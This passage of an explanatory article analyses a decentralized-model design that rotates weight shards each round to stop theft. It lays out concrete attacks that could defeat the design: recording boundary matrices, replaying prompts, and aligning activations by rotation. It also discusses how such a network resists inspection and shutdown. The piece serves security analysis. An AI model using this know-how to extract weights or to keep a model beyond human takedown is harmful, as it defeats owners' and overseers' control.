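3. Both servers erase $M$ and $M^{-1}$.

The model still computes the same function, because

$$(VM)(M^{-1}U) = VU.$$

Suppose the weights at the boundary are

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

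and the first server draws

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new weights are

$$VM = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1}U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker who combines shards from different rounds gets the wrong product:

| First shard | Second shard | Product |
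|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| New | New | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Old | New | $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 7 \\ 7 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| New | Old | $\begin{pmatrix} -4 & -1 \\ -1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$ |

The changes cancel out across the model, as they do when holders refresh Shamir shares, but each shard remains readable. To make an old first shard fit a new second one, the attacker needs $M$. After several changes, the attacker needs the product of their matrices, which the paper calls the bridge matrix. Someone who joins in time for the latest change learns only the last factor, so they can fit together only shards that are one round apart. The network makes newcomers wait two rounds so nobody can switch stages quickly enough to do this.

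In language models, the direct path that carries activations past each layer has no weights that could absorb the change, so Long and colleagues add a matrix there. This matrix depends on the random matrices at both ends of the stage, and a stolen stage therefore has to match both of its neighbours.

### What the changes cost

Long and colleagues estimated the overhead of changing the shards every 30 seconds while running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The changes added 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the data that the servers exchange and 10% to the memory they need. In training, the changes added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory.

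The recommended matrices are orthogonal, like $M$ in the example. They rotate or reflect the activations without changing their lengths, which keeps rounding errors from growing quickly. In 32-bit precision, perplexity rose by less than 0.01 after 10,000 changes, which would take about three and a half days at one change every 30 seconds. In 16-bit precision, the errors eventually made the model unusable unless each server applied the changes to a more precise copy on disk and loaded a rounded version of it.

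In tests that trained three sizes of GPT-2 with the Muon algorithm, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training. The method doesn't work with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, because Adam stores averages of squared numbers, and squaring removes the signs that a server would need to convert the averages after a change.

### The chance of collecting matching shards

With the changes in place, Long and colleagues calculate that an attacker has to obtain all $S$ stages within three consecutive rounds. The attacker can then use the known matrices to convert every shard to the middle round. The probability that this happens at some point in $T$ rounds is approximately

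$$(T-2)(3pR)^S.$$

For the attacker in the earlier example, $3pR$ is 0.03, and a million rounds give a probability of about $3.5 \times 10^{-25}$.

The result depends heavily on the size of the network. With five stages instead of 20, the probability is about 2%. Long and colleagues expect $R$ to be between 3 and 100 and $p$ to be at most 1%. With both at their upper limits, an attacker would have a 37% chance of getting all 20 stages in any given three rounds, so the changes would barely delay the theft. They acknowledge that $3pR$ has to be small, for example below 0.2.

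The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't work out the changes between distant rounds. But someone who has the same stage from two different rounds can do this by comparing the copies, as in the two-weight network. In the example, the holder of the second shard has $U$ from before the change and $M^{-1}U$ from after it, and can compute

$$(M^{-1}U)\,U^{-1} = M^{-1}.$$

A dishonest server that stays in one stage doesn't need to do this, because it learns every random matrix at its boundaries and can save each one instead of erasing it.

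Two computers would then be enough to collect the whole model. The first stays in stage 1 while the second keeps rejoining until it gets stage 2. The attacker can tell that they are neighbours because both have the same random matrix. The second computer then stays in stage 2 and records all the changes, while the first rejoins until it gets stage 3. These records allow the attacker to convert the new shard to fit the old ones. If the network assigns stages at random, each step takes about 20 attempts, so all 19 boundaries take about 380.

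Long and colleagues don't discuss this attack, and nobody appears to have tried it. The network could slow it by making newcomers wait behind many honest computers. But Long and colleagues also suggest that computers keep their assigned stage, which would help an attacker who wants to stay at one stage.

The paper considers a similar condition for simpler networks, in which the weights of a stage separate into one group for each boundary. In these networks, the attacker only has to hold each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time. With the numbers from the example, this would happen about 900 times for each pair in a million rounds. If the comparison of copies works, language models are no safer than these simpler networks.

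### Training shards that don't fit

An attacker who has shards from different rounds can also put them together and train the result until it works. To measure how much this saves, Long and colleagues define the excludability ratio

$$\mathcal{E}_r = \frac{\text{compute the attacker needs for an equivalent model}}{\text{compute the network used to train the original}}.$$

The attacker's compute includes the compute used to participate in the network. A ratio of 1 means the stolen shards save no compute, and a ratio near 0 means the attacker needs very little compute to get the model. The head start is 1 minus the ratio. Long and colleagues think even a ratio of 0.1 would deter most attackers from a very large model, because a tenth of its training cost would still be enormous.

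They tested the attack on two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one with Meta's released weights and one they had trained themselves. They changed the weights at each boundary between layers, stitched together layers from different rounds, and trained the stitched models on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. These models started at a perplexity above 60,000. They needed at least 60% of the compute of training from scratch to reach 20, close to the 19 of Meta's original.

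When training continued to a perplexity of 17, the models with orthogonal changes needed at least 80% of the compute, so their head start shrank from about 40% to about 20%. It might be smaller still for a model with much more training, so the 40% figure may overstate what an attacker would gain.

Other parts of the test probably make the attack look harder than it would be in practice. Every layer was its own stage, so each boundary between layers needed repair. Real stages often contain several layers, which still fit together after the theft. Long and colleagues found that the best learning rate was close to the usual one for fine-tuning when only a few boundaries were inconsistent, and close to the one for training from scratch when many were. This suggests that a few inconsistent boundaries are easier to repair, but the published results are for models with many of them.

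The definition of the ratio also assumes the best possible attack, while the test used ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who knows how the defence works could leave the stolen weights unchanged and train only the bridge matrices. In Llama 3.2 1B, each of these has about 4.2 million entries, so the attacker would have far fewer values to train than the model's billion weights. The paper reports no such test. This attack may still be difficult, since the training has to work through many bad boundaries at once.

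All the experiments simulated the network on a single machine, so they could not show how the method performs with slow connections or whether participants can learn something from other servers' response times.

### Sending the same prompt twice

Activations offer another way to find the bridge matrix. Suppose an attacker holds the stage before a boundary in one round and the stage after it in a much later round. If the same prompts pass through the model both times, the activations at the boundary satisfy

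$$X_{\text{later}} = X_{\text{earlier}}\,B,$$

where $B$ is the bridge matrix. In the example, one input gives the activations (1, 2) before the change and (−1, 2) after it. A second input gives (3, 1) and then (1, 3). Only $M$ turns both of the earlier pairs into the later ones, so two inputs are enough to find it.

Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 activations per token at each boundary, so the attacker would need at least 2,048 suitable tokens. A batch of four 1,024-token texts might contain enough. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

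Long and colleagues reply that the same inputs are very unlikely to reach the attacker twice, because the network distributes a huge amount of data at random. An attacker who also controls an earlier stage could send false activations to force a match. To counter this, they propose comparing each server's activations with those from earlier rounds and from other copies of the same stage, and expelling servers whose activations look unusual.

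This reply is more convincing for training than for a public service, because an attacker can also be a customer and send the same ordinary prompts as often as necessary. A service may also provide the matching inputs by starting every conversation with the same instructions. In a language model of this kind, later text doesn't affect the activations of earlier tokens, so these instructions would produce the same activations each time, apart from the random changes.

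The attacker would still have to recognise the repeated prompts, but orthogonal matrices make this easier because they preserve the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them. In the example, the squared lengths of the two vectors are 5 and 10 before and after the change. Matrices that also stretch the activations would hide this pattern, but they cause problems in training. Moderate stretching raised the final loss of the smallest GPT-2 from 3.28 to 3.66.

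### Matching activations without the same prompts

An attacker who has no repeated prompts might still be able to work out the rotation from the overall distribution of the activations. If the activations vary most along one direction before the change, then with enough ordinary text they will vary most along the rotated version of that direction afterwards. The attacker could rank the directions before and after the change by how much the activations vary along them, then match those with the same rank. Each match would leave two possibilities, since a direction can point either way, but any asymmetry in the activations could settle this. Directions with nearly equal variation would be harder to tell apart.

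Long and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind. They mention orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method for finding the rotation that best turns one set of vectors into another, but only for matched inputs. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method requires that both sets have the same number of dimensions, that the relation between them is linear, and that someone knows or can infer which vectors belong together. Orthogonal changes meet the first two conditions exactly. An attacker would lack only the pairs, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, cites several studies that align two sets of vectors without known pairs.

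Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They trained a system, vec2vec, to translate between two models' embeddings, using a million texts embedded by one model and a million different texts embedded by the other. To test it, they translated the embedding of a text and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other model. For texts similar to the training data, the closest match was the other model's embedding of the same text 82 to 100% of the time, depending on the models. The system was less reliable on medical records, where the success rate for one pair of models was 1%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

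Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found a simpler method that worked as well or better:

1. Sort the embeddings from each model into clusters.
2. Match the clusters by comparing how similar they are to one another within each model. If three clusters are close together in one model, the corresponding three should be close together in the other.
3. Use the matched clusters to pair each embedding with an average of similar ones from the other model, and find the rotation that fits these pairs best.
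4. Apply the rotation, look for better pairs and repeat.

The method used about 60,000 texts and ran on an ordinary processor. The final map was linear and almost a rotation, even though the two models had different designs and training.

The attacker on an Unextractable Protocol Model has an easier problem in some ways, because both sets of activations come from the same model and are related by an exact rotation rather than an approximate one. A server also sees far more than 60,000 tokens. But Dar and Jha and colleagues aligned embeddings of whole texts, mostly with 768 dimensions, while the attacker has to align activations of single tokens with 2,048 or more. Small errors at one boundary could also grow at the next. Even so, a rough estimate of each bridge matrix might be a good starting point for training and could bring the excludability ratio well below 0.6.

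### A model that nobody can inspect or switch off

Long and colleagues warn that their method also prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights. Safety researchers couldn't examine the complete model for unwanted behaviour, and someone could use the method to run a harmful service without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation. Long and colleagues suggest a diverse group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules for its use, and the network should publish continuous measurements for outsiders to check.

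In 2024, Long called the difficulty of stopping such a model the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its own servers, but a model spread over many independent computers keeps running as long as enough of them stay online. To stop it, the participants would have to give up their income and withdraw at nearly the same time, without anyone taking their places.

During training, outsiders might be able to sabotage a dangerous model by joining the network and sending false results. A network that reliably checks everyone's work would prevent this too. Long thinks the only option left might then be to physically disrupt the communication infrastructure.

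He nevertheless expects this kind of development to reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, partly because the code and training data would be public. He also argues that nobody could take the weights and remove the model's safeguards, but this depends on the model being as hard to extract as its designers believe.
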